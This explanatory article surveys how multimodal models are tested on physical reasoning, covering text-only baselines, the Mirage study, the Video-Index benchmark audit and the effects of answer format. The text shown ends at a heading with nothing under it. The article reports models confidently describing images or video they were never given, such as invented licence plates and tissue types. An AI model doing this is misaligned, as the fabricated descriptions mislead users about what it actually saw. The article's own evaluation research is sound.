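# Whether multimodal AI models understand physics, and how to test it without rewarding guesses from language

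## What would it mean for a multimodal model to understand physics?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text, and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about video clips. Some of those questions concern physical events, such as whether a stack of boxes will topple, or where a ball went after it rolled behind a screen. Researchers collect such questions into benchmarks, which are fixed sets with known answers, and compare models by the share each gets right.

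Some models score well on physics benchmarks, but a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. *ChronoPhyBench* (2026), which introduces a collection of more than 10,000 annotated videos, opens with the concern that a model may rely on language priors instead of reasoning from the scene it receives. A language prior is what a model expects from the statistics of text, before it looks at the image or video. The way developers build these models makes this concern reasonable.

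### From video frames to words

Most open multimodal models have a vision encoder that turns pictures into numbers, a language model, and a small connector between them. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and calls the overall design common.

1. Software picks frames from the video, two for each second, up to 128 in ordinary training. If the video is too long for that, it spreads the 128 frames evenly.
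2. The vision encoder divides each frame into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch.
3. The connector pools each 3 × 3 block of patches into one list and converts it to the format that the language model uses for words. The result is a visual token. (A token is the unit that a language model reads. In text it is a word or a piece of one.)
4. The language model takes in the visual tokens, with written timestamps between frames, along with the question. It then produces its answer one token at a time.

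With frames of 336 × 336 pixels and patches of 14 × 14, for instance, the encoder makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches per frame, which pooling reduces to 64 tokens. This input doesn't include the speed of any object. A ball that crosses a table in one second appears in two or three frames, and the model has to work out its speed from the change in position between them.

Developers usually finish training the language model before they attach the vision encoder. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models on more than 30 trillion tokens of text, then on about 5 trillion more with a larger share of science, code and reasoning. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes two later stages, which trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens and then all the parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion. Those 2.1 trillion tokens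 mixed plain text with visual material, and the first trillion included only "a small amount of video data", though the share of video grew afterwards. The initial text training therefore used more than sixteen times as many tokens as the two later stages combined.

A model trained on text first has been trained on many sentences about dropped cups and rolling balls, and probably many physics textbooks, before it receives its first image. Most of what it can state about falling objects may well come from that text. Token counts cannot prove this, and one recent result complicates it. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) estimates that a token of plain text helps a small model predict image captions about 1.3% as much as a caption token does. Going by that figure, text may teach a model that balls fall, but it does almost nothing to teach it where the ball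 is in a picture.

The other complication is that the order of training is changing. Liew and colleagues report that early fusion, which mixes images with text from the start, has recently gained ground. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Language Modeling* that when a model starts from a finished language model, it is hard to tell what the visual training added. They therefore trained their own models from scratch on text, images and video. They found that the models' ability to predict the next view when a camera moves through a scene came mainly from general training, on ordinary video for example, with little need for specialised navigation data. So text need not be the only source of physical knowledge. It is hard to say how far this applies to the strongest commercial models, because their makers keep their data and training methods private.

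### Textbook physics and intuitive physics

"Physics" covers two abilities that tests often fail to separate. The first, textbook physics, is solving stated problems. For example, if a ball rolls off a table 0.8 metres high at 2 metres per second, how far from the table does it land? The fall takes √(2h/g) = √(1.6/9.8) ≈ 0.4 seconds, so the ball lands about 0.8 metres away. The text gives the height and speed, so a model without vision can solve the problem.

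Intuitive physics means the everyday expectations that let a person glance at a table and move a glass away from the edge. It needs no formulas, and formulas do not guarantee it. When psychologists asked people to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a spiral tube, many of them, physics students included, drew a path that went on curving. (The ball in fact leaves in a straight line.)

A text question that looks like a test of intuitive physics may not test it. *GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated videos, discusses an older test item in which someone pours water into a glass and the model must choose whether the effect is a full glass or a quenched thirst. A model can answer correctly by matching one pattern of words to another, so the item cannot show whether the model knows what water looks like or how it behaves.

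GRASP takes its list of expectations from research on infants, who tend to react with surprise when an event breaks one. Six of them recur across most tests:

- Permanence: an object continues to exist while something hides it.
- Immutability: an object does not change its size, shape or colour by itself.
- Continuity: an object moves along an unbroken path and does not jump from place to place.
- Solidity: two objects cannot occupy the same place at the same time, so a ball cannot pass through a wall.
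- Gravity: an object without support moves downward.
- Support: an object is stable on a platform and loses that stability once it is off it.

GRASP adds collision (a moving object displaces what it hits) and inertia (objects do not change their motion spontaneously). *IntPhys 2* (2025), a more recent video benchmark, tests only the first four categories on the list. These categories can overlap. If a ball rolls towards a barrier, disappears behind a screen and turns up on the far side, it may have gone through the barrier, which breaks solidity, or jumped past it, which breaks continuity. Jassim and colleagues could not always distinguish the two.

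### Three routes to "it falls"

Suppose a model is shown a video of a ball rolling across a table towards the edge. The video ends before the ball reaches the edge, and the model is asked what happens next. It can arrive at the correct answer, that the ball falls to the floor, in at least three ways.

A model can answer some physics questions from the words alone. In stories, jokes and safety advice, a ball that rolls towards the edge of a table nearly always goes over, so "it falls" is the likely answer whatever the video shows. The same thing happens with questions that sound entirely visual. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) tested models on estimating real-world measurements from a single picture, and reports that a correct estimate may come from knowing the kind of object and its usual size.

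The model can use a surface feature of one frame. In the last frame the ball is near the edge, and things near edges tend to fall. Removing the video would lower the model's score, because this method uses the image. But the model is ignoring the motion, so it would give the same answer for a ball at rest in the same spot.

Or it can track the ball, which takes more than one frame. As Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey, *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, some physical variables, such as position and size, are visible in a single image, but velocity shows only over time, and mass often shows only when objects interact. Say the ball is 65 cm, 40 cm and 20 cm from the edge in three frames half a second apart. It covered 25 cm and then 20 cm, so its average speed dropped from 50 to 40 cm per second. It is slowing by 20 cm per second every second, so its speed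 at the third frame is 35 cm per second. It needs v²/2a = 35²/(2 × 20) ≈ 31 cm to stop but has only 20 cm, so it falls.

If the table were 15 cm longer and the ball moved the same way, it would have 35 cm left, need 31 cm to stop, and stop about 4 cm short of the edge. The question's wording would be the same and the ball would still be near the edge, so a model that guessed from either cue would wrongly answer that the ball falls off.

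If the original table has a raised lip along its edge, higher than the centre of the ball, the ball hits the lip and stays on the table. This change also makes the calculation above fail, because it tracked only the ball. To predict the outcome correctly, a model has to register the lip as well as the ball, and apply solidity.

| Scene | What happens | Words alone | "Near the edge" | Tracking the ball only | Tracking ball and lip |
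|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain edge, 20 cm to go | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Plain edge, 35 cm to go | Stops short | Falls | Falls | Stops short | Stops short |
| Raised lip, 20 cm to go | Stays on | Falls | Falls | Falls | Stays on |

The lip is a realistic trap. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) examined eleven open models and found that when an image contradicts what they expect, they often answer from the expectation. But a model could still pass the third row by using a shortcut, a cue that yields the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. It could learn the rule "lip means it stays" without predicting any motion. A gap in the lip, in the ball's path, would expose a model that relies on this rule.

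### A working definition

The example suggests three conditions a model should meet before we credit it with understanding. First, its answers should be grounded, meaning that they depend on the physical state shown and change when the distance, the speed or the lip changes. Second, its answers should not depend on irrelevant details, such as the colour of the tablecloth, whether the picture is mirrored or how the question is worded. Third, its answers should extend to new cases and to interventions, which are deliberate changes to the scene such as sawing off the lip or tilting the table. The third condition is needed because a long enough list of memorised cases could satisfy the other two.

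A model can meet this definition to a greater or lesser degree, and for some kinds of event but not others. It might meet it for rolling balls and fail it for liquids. The definition covers only a model's answers, so the model doesn't have to explain itself or state a law. It also leaves open whether a system trained on text and pictures can mean anything by the word "ball". Nor does a wrong answer show where the model failed, since a model that overlooks the lip and one that sees it but ignores solidity will both answer "it falls". *Ill-Posed by Design* raises the same problem with wrong measurements. Because of this problem, Jassim and colleagues built GRASP in two levels, with simple questions about colour, shape and direction before any about plausibility.

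The definition doesn't specify a method either. A model could satisfy it by running something like an internal simulation or by applying a good set of rules. Psychologists have debated for decades whether people reason about physics by simulation or by rules.

### Simulation and rules of thumb in people

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposes that people have an "intuitive physics engine", a mental counterpart of the software that moves objects in video games. On this account, a person builds a rough three-dimensional model of the scene and runs it forward in small time steps. They repeat this a few times with slightly different positions and small random pushes, because eyesight is imprecise and something may bump the table. Their judgement summarises the results. For the rolling ball, perhaps most runs end on the floor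 and a few stop short, which would explain why people think in terms of "probably".

To test the idea, they showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked whether each would fall. The average judgements had a correlation of 0.92 with the noisy simulation, compared with 0.64 for an exact physics calculation. People were right about 66% of the time, and the simulation made some of the same mistakes. One tower stood up but was so delicately balanced that almost any small error in perceiving it would make it seem bound to fall, and both people and the simulation rated it among the least stable. Predictions based on features such as the tower's height and the positions of the blocks, with no physics involved, matched people's judgements consistently less well than the simulation did.

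Their last experiment resembles the raised lip case. Ten people saw red and yellow blocks on a table and judged which colour was more likely to land on the floor if something bumped the table. Some tables were flat and others had short obstacles fixed along the edges. People took the obstacles into account. Their answers correlated at 0.89 with a simulation that included the obstacles and at 0.68 with one that ignored them.

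The rival account holds that people rely on rules of thumb. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* gives the example of someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table and expects a half-supported plate to fall too, because the two situations look alike. The "near the edge" route is a rule of this type. It is quick and usually right, but it fails when a familiar-looking scene works differently.

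The case against explaining people's physical reasoning purely as simulation is based on errors that a simulator should not make. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports three experiments in which people lost track of which object was which, predicted physical events in the wrong order, and rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone, which can't be true. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, also argue against the idea that people have physics engines in their heads.

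There is some evidence that people use both simulation and rules. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, asked 43 students how far they would have to tilt a cup before marbles fell out of it, for 54 combinations of cup and marbles. People overestimated small angles, as did a noisy simulation. They underestimated large angles, which the simulation could not reproduce but a weighted sum of four features could. The model that fit best simulates up to a certain amount of computation, then switches to the weighted sum. The two accounts may also be more similar than they sound, since *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that rules could be as general as simulation if they described physical behaviour broadly enough.

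These errors don't make people poor judges of everyday physics. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* attributes errors such as the curved path partly to the artificial way experimenters posed the problems, and calls people's predictions of motion nearly optimal for most purposes. But people are a noisy standard for a model, since they judged about 80% of GRASP's videos correctly, where random guessing would get 50%.

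## How many physics questions can be answered without watching the video?

The simplest way to find out whether a question needs its video is to ask it without the video, which researchers call a text-only or blind test. They compare the model's score with chance, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four answer options and 50% with two. A model that scores well above chance without the video must be using clues in the text. If it scores at chance, the text isn't helping, and any improvement when the video is restored is due to the video.

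Much of the evidence comes from photographs, medical scans and general video, so some care is needed before applying it to physics.

### The first text-only tests

*VQA* (Antol, Agrawal and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large collection of free-form questions about photographs, along with several simple systems for comparison. One system received only the question and answered about half of the open-ended questions correctly, while the best system that received the photographs answered about 58% correctly. Some answers to everyday questions are much more common than others. For example, people mostly ask "Is there a dog in the picture?" when there is a dog, so "yes" is usually correct.

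In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2018) introduced a harder test called VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". They sorted existing questions into new training and test sets so that the most common answers differed between the two. "Tennis" might be the usual answer to "What sport is this?" in training, for example, and "skiing" in the test. Existing systems did far worse on the new split, and some lost half their accuracy or more.

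A text-only test measures how well a model can answer from the words alone, but not whether it relies on them when it also has the picture. VQA-CP tests for that reliance. Its systems had the photographs the whole time and still gave the answers that had been common in training. The method is hard to repeat today because it requires control of the training set, and a current model gets its language priors from trillions of words that nobody can sort into a new split. Most recent work has gone back to removing the image.

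### Models that describe images nobody sent

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University tested how current models respond to questions about an image they haven't been given. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as what number a licence plate shows or what tissue is on a microscope slide, and sent them as plain text. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any doubt. A reply that did neither counted as a "mirage".

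All the models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the team added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than in their APIs, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment brought them back.

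The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number. Asked the same question about a slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Because such descriptions read just like real ones, a model's written reasoning is poor evidence that it used the image. A model could fluently describe how a ball slowed down and stopped without having received the video.

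The researchers then measured how much these text-only answers are worth on real benchmarks. They ran four leading models on six widely used tests, first normally and then with the images or video silently left out. For each combination they calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. On individual benchmarks, the figure ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. None of the six benchmarks is about physics. Three cover medicine and microscopy, two cover academic subjects, and one covers general video.

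Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The model had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading systems may have hundreds of billions. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, the small model beat all the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist.

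The text model had 100,000 examples from which to learn how the benchmark's questions are written, which findings tend to be correct and what the wrong options look like. The radiologists had none of that practice and had to rely on the images. The result shows that learning these patterns is enough to outscore an expert, not that a text model can read X-rays. Physics benchmarks that software generates from templates could have the same weakness, since every template repeats the same patterns thousands of times.

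### Telling the model to guess

Before this study, a common way to find questions that don't need an image was to tell a model that the image was missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on all three when the model was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, removing the image silently gave the higher score in 23 of 30 academic subjects, telling the model to guess did so in 5, and the two methods tied in 2.

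The researchers did not look inside the models, but they infer that a model told to guess works cautiously from the question's wording, while a model that proceeds as if it had an image also uses patterns it has learned about how such questions usually go. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's text-only accuracy on two benchmarks, which fits this explanation and also suggests that some of the questions were in its training data. Whatever the mechanism, telling a model that it has no image can make a benchmark look less vulnerable to guessing than it is.

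### What the mirage score hides

The mirage score has a flaw, which is that it gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 80% on a four-option test with images and 60% without them. Its mirage score is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, which sounds as though three quarters of its ability has nothing to do with seeing. But a quarter of the answers would be right by luck in either condition. Removing chance from both figures gives

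(60 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) = 35 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.64

The gap grows as the text-only score falls. If the text contained no clues to the answers and the model guessed at random without the images, the corrected figure would be 0, but the mirage score would still be 25 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.31.

The same problem affects another of the study's main findings, that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy gained from images. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. Random guessing scores 50% on those, which leaves at most 50 points for images to add, so the finding would hold there for almost any model that isn't perfect.

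Even the corrected figure describes the benchmark better than the model. A person who can guess what happens to a glass dropped on concrete will still watch the video if there is one. Asadi and colleagues likewise claim only that these benchmarks often cannot show whether models use images, not that models never use them.

### Deleting the questions that leak

Their remedy is a procedure called B-Clean. Each model answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete every question that any model got right and test all the models, with images, on the rest. They can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and remove any remaining questions it can answer.

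With three models and without the extra step, B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, shrank from 1,042 questions to 240. Accuracy on the remaining questions was much lower than on the full set, falling from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1, from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 63.5% to 22.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

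Those low scores don't measure the models' true visual ability. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − (4/5)³ ≈ 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would delete about half of a flawless benchmark. It also leaves a biased sample, because the remaining questions are the ones the models got wrong from text alone. A model that ignored the images and repeated its text-only answers would score zero. GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because it repeated its earlier wrong answers to some questions even when it had the image. The researchers warn that the scores are only good for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

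### An audit of 115 video benchmarks

Removing the whole video doesn't show whether a model needs only part of it, as with the "near the edge" answer to the rolling-ball question. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in finer steps on 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from each. Its "attackers" are systems that try to answer without the intended ability, and they receive more information at each of five levels.

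For each level they calculate the benchmark's exploitability, written ε, which is the accuracy of the best attacker so far minus chance:

ε = (accuracy of the best attacker) − c

Here c is chance. Attackers from the lower levels stay in the running, so ε can only stay the same or rise from one level to the next. They also need a score to compare it with, and for this they use s*, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash when it gets 32 frames of the video. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where

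ε ≥ s* − c − 5 percentage points

Since c appears on both sides, it cancels, and the rule tests whether some attacker scores within five points of a normal model that has the video. The five-point margin allows for sampling error with 300 questions.

PAI-Bench-U, a benchmark for AI meant to operate in the physical world, illustrates the rule. Chance is about 25% and the reference model scores about 61%, so an attacker would need to score about 31 points above chance to break the benchmark. The best attacker scores 6 points above chance when given only the answer options, 9 with the question added, 10 with other questions and their answers, and 25 with a frame or captions. Attackers given shuffled or shortened video do no better, so none breaks the benchmark.

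| Level | What the attackers can use | Benchmarks breaking here (of 115) | Spatial and physical ones (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options alone | 17 | 4 |
| Text | The question and the options | 13 | 1 |
| Pool | Other questions with their answers | 5 | 2 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 | 2 |
| Order | Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 | 4 |
| Never breaks | | 38 | 7 |

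Attackers break 35 of the 115 benchmarks without seeing any frames, including 7 of the 20 that mainly test spatial and physical abilities.

Two attackers try to answer without the video or the question. One always picks the most common answer position. The other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, reads only the answer options. On ExAct, a set of questions about how well people perform skilled activities, Claude picked the right option 240 times out of 300. In one of those questions, four options refer to "the player" and the correct one refers to "the participant", so a reader can spot the odd one out without seeing the question.

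**Text.** Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each read the question and the options. Their best result on any benchmark was 71 points above chance. On four benchmarks that had passed the options level, a model without the video scored higher than the reference model with it. The prompt told both models that they had no video and should guess. The *Mirage* comparison suggests this may have lowered their scores, so 13 is probably an underestimate.

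In the **pool** setting, an attacker can see other questions from the evaluation and their answers. The simplest attacker finds the most similar earlier question and copies its answer. This works well on TimeScope, a long-video benchmark, because TimeScope asks identical questions with identical answers about different videos. PAI-Bench-U holds up against attackers that can copy only from its own questions. But it shares 191 questions with another benchmark, PhysicalAI, and an attacker that could copy from other benchmarks reached 57 points above chance. A model trained on data that included one of the two would have a large advantage on the other.

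One attack uses the middle frame of the video. Another uses 32 short captions, which a small model wrote for 32 separate frames without access to the question. Among 78 benchmarks with complete results, the caption attack came within five points of the reference on 23, compared with 8 for the single frame. In one example, the question was why a blade stopped moving, and the options included a baby, a lady, a girl and a man. The only person the captions mentioned was a man with a small drone in a garden, which was enough to identify the man as the answer.

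Captions are less useful when the answer depends on quantities. Three captions that each read "a ball on a table" leave out the distances that determine whether the ball will stop in time.

At the **Order** level, the attackers receive either all 32 frames in random order or frames from only a tenth of the video. Across the 51 benchmarks with both results, models given shuffled frames kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy, so frame order makes almost no difference for many of these questions. Models given a tenth of the video kept a median of 78%.

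Like the mirage score, that 96% is a raw ratio, so it includes some lucky guesses. On a two-option test where a model scores 57% with the full video, guessing at random after the shuffling would still preserve 50 ÷ 57 ≈ 88% of that score.

Shuffling the frames also removes less information than it seems to. A model that receives the three frames of the ball at 65, 40 and 20 cm from the edge out of order can still sort them by position. It can't tell from the positions alone whether the ball is approaching the edge and slowing down or moving away and speeding up. But a model that knows a ball rolling freely on a table slows down can rule out the second possibility, and it would keep its score under shuffling because it understood the motion. A high retention figure is therefore a reason to suspect that a question doesn't need the order of events, but it doesn't prove it.

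Many questions don't depend on order. When Song and colleagues applied the order attacks only to benchmarks about time, and stopped penalizing knowledge benchmarks when models could answer without the video, the number of benchmarks that never broke rose from 38 to 53.

Newer benchmarks did worse, with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026 breaking before any frame was used, compared with 19% of those released up to 2024. Text-level breaks account for much of the difference, occurring in 12 of the 89 newer benchmarks and 1 of the 26 older ones. Song and colleagues suggest this is because language models now write or polish many of the questions, which can reveal the answer in the wording. If so, a physics benchmark that uses a language model to write its questions needs a text-only test more than an older handmade one does.

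### When a benchmark breaks because it is hard

The breaking rule compares the attackers with the reference model, so it does not distinguish a strong attacker from a weak reference model. This matters a great deal for physics. If the reference model is near chance even with the video, an attacker can come within five points of it by guessing.

EgoPlan-Bench tests planning from first-person video with four-option questions. The reference model scores 29.3%, so an attacker needs only 24.3% to break the benchmark, which is less than the 25% expected from random guessing. The benchmark is therefore listed as broken at the options level, even though its options give away very little and the best attacker at that level is only 3 points above chance. "Undecided" would be a more accurate label, because the reference model couldn't do the task and there was no real score for a shortcut to match.

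Song and colleagues partly allow for this by giving the reference model 128 frames instead of 32 when it is near chance on a benchmark of long videos. They also repeated the count with other settings, and the number of benchmarks that never break changed a lot. It rose from 38 to 48 with Claude Opus 5 as the reference model and to 45 with a tolerance of 3 points, and it fell to 19 with a tolerance of 8 points. Newer benchmarks broke earlier in all of these versions, so that finding is safer to rely on than the figure of 38.

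### The physics benchmarks

The audit leaves out PhysBench (2025), which covers topics such as gravity, collisions and how materials behave, and MVP, which consists of paired videos. Both are among the best-known physics benchmarks for multimodal models. The audit does include three benchmarks that bear directly on the physical world, namely PAI-Bench-U, IntPhys 2 (videos of possible and impossible events) and ContPhy (materials such as liquids and ropes). The table sets these three beside two general benchmarks that appear in both the *Mirage* study and the audit. The last two columns apply the mirage score and its corrected version to the audit's results.

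| Benchmark | Chance | Question and options only | With 32 frames | Raw ratio | Ratio after removing chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 | 50.0% | 51.7% | 57.0% | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| ContPhy | 30.8% | 33.1% | 55.8% | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| PAI-Bench-U | 25.2% | 34.2% | 60.7% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Video-MME (general video) | 25.0% | 52.0% | 70.2% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Video-MMMU (academic lectures) | 11.9% | 48.5% | 70.5% | 0.69 | 0.62 |

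The raw ratios for the two general benchmarks, 0.74 and 0.69, are close to the 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues reported, even though the audit used different models. After correcting for chance, the question text accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the score on the three physical benchmarks, compared with about 60% on the general ones. This makes sense, since general knowledge helps a lot in answering a question about a lecture but very little in judging which of two simulated ropes is longer.

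Three benchmarks is a small sample, and the models were deliberately guessing, but these results do not support the idea that models pass physics tests mainly by reading the questions. They suggest that a more common problem is questions that need only part of the video. On ContPhy, a single frame raises accuracy from 33% to 47%, about 60% of the gain from all 32 frames, and 32 shuffled frames keep 88% of the full-video score. One-sentence captions leave accuracy at about 34%, so they don't capture the useful information in the frames.

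On IntPhys 2, the text-only score is 1.7 points above chance, which, with 300 questions, is indistinguishable from guessing. The score with the video isn't much better, so the raw ratio of 0.91, which would make IntPhys 2 look like the leakiest of the five benchmarks, is misleading. Under the breaking rule, an attacker needs 52.0%. The text-only readers just miss this at 51.7%, and the reader of frame captions just clears it at 52.3%, so either verdict would depend on about one question in 300.

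One result on IntPhys 2 suggests that the model wasn't guessing at random. Of 298 questions it answered both with and without the video, it got 118 right only with the video and 103 right only without it. Since each question has two options, the model changed its answer on 221 of the 298, or 74%, whereas two sets of independent coin tosses would differ on about half. One explanation is that the model leans towards one answer without the video, for instance that the event is possible, and towards the opposite answer with it. Either habit scores about 50% on a balanced test. The video clearly affected the model's answers, but it mostly didn't help the model tell possible events from impossible ones.

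### Scores on the questions that survive

Song and colleagues also used the audit to build a new test. They removed questions that small models could answer by a shortcut, checked the answers to the hardest remaining questions, and kept 840. These are split into four groups of 210, one of which covers spatial and physical questions.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could run its own tools to search and enlarge the video, scored 79.3% on the 840 questions with the video and 18.7% without it. It scored 80.4% on the spatial and physical group. Human volunteers scored 55.0% overall and 56.0% on that group. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% when it received a fixed set of frames and 70.6% when it could use tools. So the best current models rely heavily on the video when a question requires it, and on this test they used it better than the volunteers did.

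Nine open models scored between 9.4% and 19.0%, but the screening made the test especially hard for them. It removed any question that a small version of Qwen3-VL could answer from 32 frames, which excluded many questions that models of that type get right. B-Clean has the same bias. The group also mixes spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer, with physical ones, so the overall score doesn't show how well a model did on each kind.

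### Asking when and where

Another way to make guessing harder is to ask when and where an event happened as well as what it was. In *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) point out that benchmarks such as PhysBench mostly use categories or multiple choice, so a model can do well without finding the event in the video. Their benchmark has 1,560 real clips of cooking, traffic and people handling objects, sorted into gravity, fluids, collisions, deformation, friction and changes of state. For each clip, a model has to identify the event, give its start and end times, and mark its location in the picture with a rectangle.

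They score the time and the place by overlap, which is the part the answer and the correct region share, divided by everything either one covers. If an event lasts from second 2 to second 6 and the model answers 4 to 8, the two share 2 of the 6 seconds they cover together, so the overlap is 0.33.

Of the ten open models tested, Qwen3-VL was the best at naming events, with an accuracy of 0.69, but its average overlap in time was only 0.18. VideoLLaMA3 scored 0.32 for naming and 0.55 for time. No model scored above 0.073 for place, which is about what two rectangles of the same size would score if they shared 14% of their area. Models often named an event correctly but pointed to the wrong part of the picture.

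These separate scores are more informative than the combined one that the study uses to rank the models:

combined score = −⅓ × [ln(1 − what + e) + ln(1 − when + e) + ln(1 − where + e)]

Here e is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. One near-perfect part can make the score high, although Osmanli and colleagues describe it as high only when all three parts are strong. This happens because each term grows very quickly as its part approaches 1. If e is 0.001, a model that names the event perfectly but gets the time and place completely wrong scores about 2.3, while a model that is half right on all three scores about 0.7.

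The study also tested the same clips with shuffled frames, with blurred grey frames and with half the frames blacked out. Eight of the ten models got a higher combined score with shuffled frames than with the original video. Osmanli and colleagues attribute these gains mostly to clips on which the model had already done badly, and do not treat them as a sign of better reasoning. The wording of the question mattered more. The average combined score was 1.78 when the question used physics terms, 1.14 when it was more general and 0.55 when it was neutral, even though the correct time and place stayed the same. Qwen3-VL dropped from 2.55 to 0.12. Some of this may come from the scoring, because the correct description of the event was shorter for the versions without physics terms, but such a large fall suggests that the physics wording helped the model.

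The place scores may be unreliable because software drew the rectangles used as correct answers, and people checked only about 120 of the records. None of the four versions of the input removes the video entirely, so it is unclear how well a model could do on the time scores by guessing. Many of the clips are short and show one action, so a model that had not seen them could do fairly well by answering "from beginning to end."

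## What does the question-and-answer format add to a score, or hide?

Even when a model receives the whole video, its score depends on how researchers ask the question and mark the answer. Multiple-choice options can raise the score because the model only has to pick one. Strict marking or a wrong answer key can lower it.

### Multiple choice against free answers

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, compared formats on six video benchmarks, none of them devoted to physics. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash answered each question with the options and again without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini scored each free answer from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option, and scores of at least 80 counted as correct. The researchers also had a language model that had not received the video pick the option closest to each free answer, then marked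 that choice as a multiple-choice answer.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free answer, Claude marks | Free answer, GPT marks | Free answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
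| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

On EgoSchema, which asks about first-person videos, scores drop by 50 points or more without the answer options. Much of that drop comes from the marking. Both markers gave an average of about 58 out of 100, so many answers were partly right but fell short of the pass mark of 80. EgoSchema's correct options are one-sentence summaries of a whole video, such as "C uses a clay mould to shape the clay into bricks", where C is the person wearing the camera. A free answer that describes the same work with a different emphasis can lose marks. The drop also depends on the pass mark. Across all the benchmarks and systems in the study, multiple choice scored higher than free answers by an average of 13 points with a pass mark of 50, 29 points at 80 and 42 points at 90.

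When a model matched the free answers to the options, the EgoSchema score rose back to 73.9%, about 7 points below multiple choice. This method may be too generous, since the matching model sees the options and can assign a vague answer to the closest one. On LVBench, a set of questions about long videos, a 16-point gap remained, partly because 12.6% of the free answers matched no option and were marked wrong. So the options raise the score, but by much less than the strict marking suggests.

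A system might use the answer options to decide which parts of a video to inspect, or only to choose its final answer. Piercy and colleagues separated these two uses with a method they call option-delayed replay. They tested three agents, systems in which a language model inspects a video step by step by calling tools, such as one that searches for a clip and one that examines particular frames.

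1. The agent gets the question without the options and works through the video until it gives a free answer. The software records every step.
2. The researchers restore that record up to a chosen point, either halfway through or at the end.
3. They reveal the options. From the halfway point the agent can continue to search, but at the end it can only pick an option.

Showing the answer options only at the end, rather than from the start, changed scores by no more than 3.4 points in all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark. One agent, Gaia, scored 81.0% on EgoSchema with the options throughout and 80.8% with them at the last step. When the options appeared halfway, the agents used clip search for 10.1% of their next actions instead of 4.0% and inspected individual frames less often, but they did not stop earlier or look at different parts of the video. So the options mostly help with the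 final choice and very little with finding the evidence.

Replay shows when the options help, but not whether that help is legitimate. Options show a model how detailed its answer should be, which is harmless. They also let it eliminate unlikely answers. Gemini scored 47.6% on EgoSchema, where chance is 20%, when given the question and options but no video. An agent that receives the options at the last step can still use those clues, as the attackers in *Video-Index* did with the options alone.

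The mix of options can also affect a score. *TRAVL* (2025) examines Impossible Videos, a benchmark about clips of impossible events. Each of its questions has four implausible options and one plausible one, which steers a model towards an implausible answer even when it has no video. *TRAVL* introduces a replacement, ImplausiBench, whose questions have three implausible options, three plausible ones and "none of the above".

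### Correct answers marked wrong

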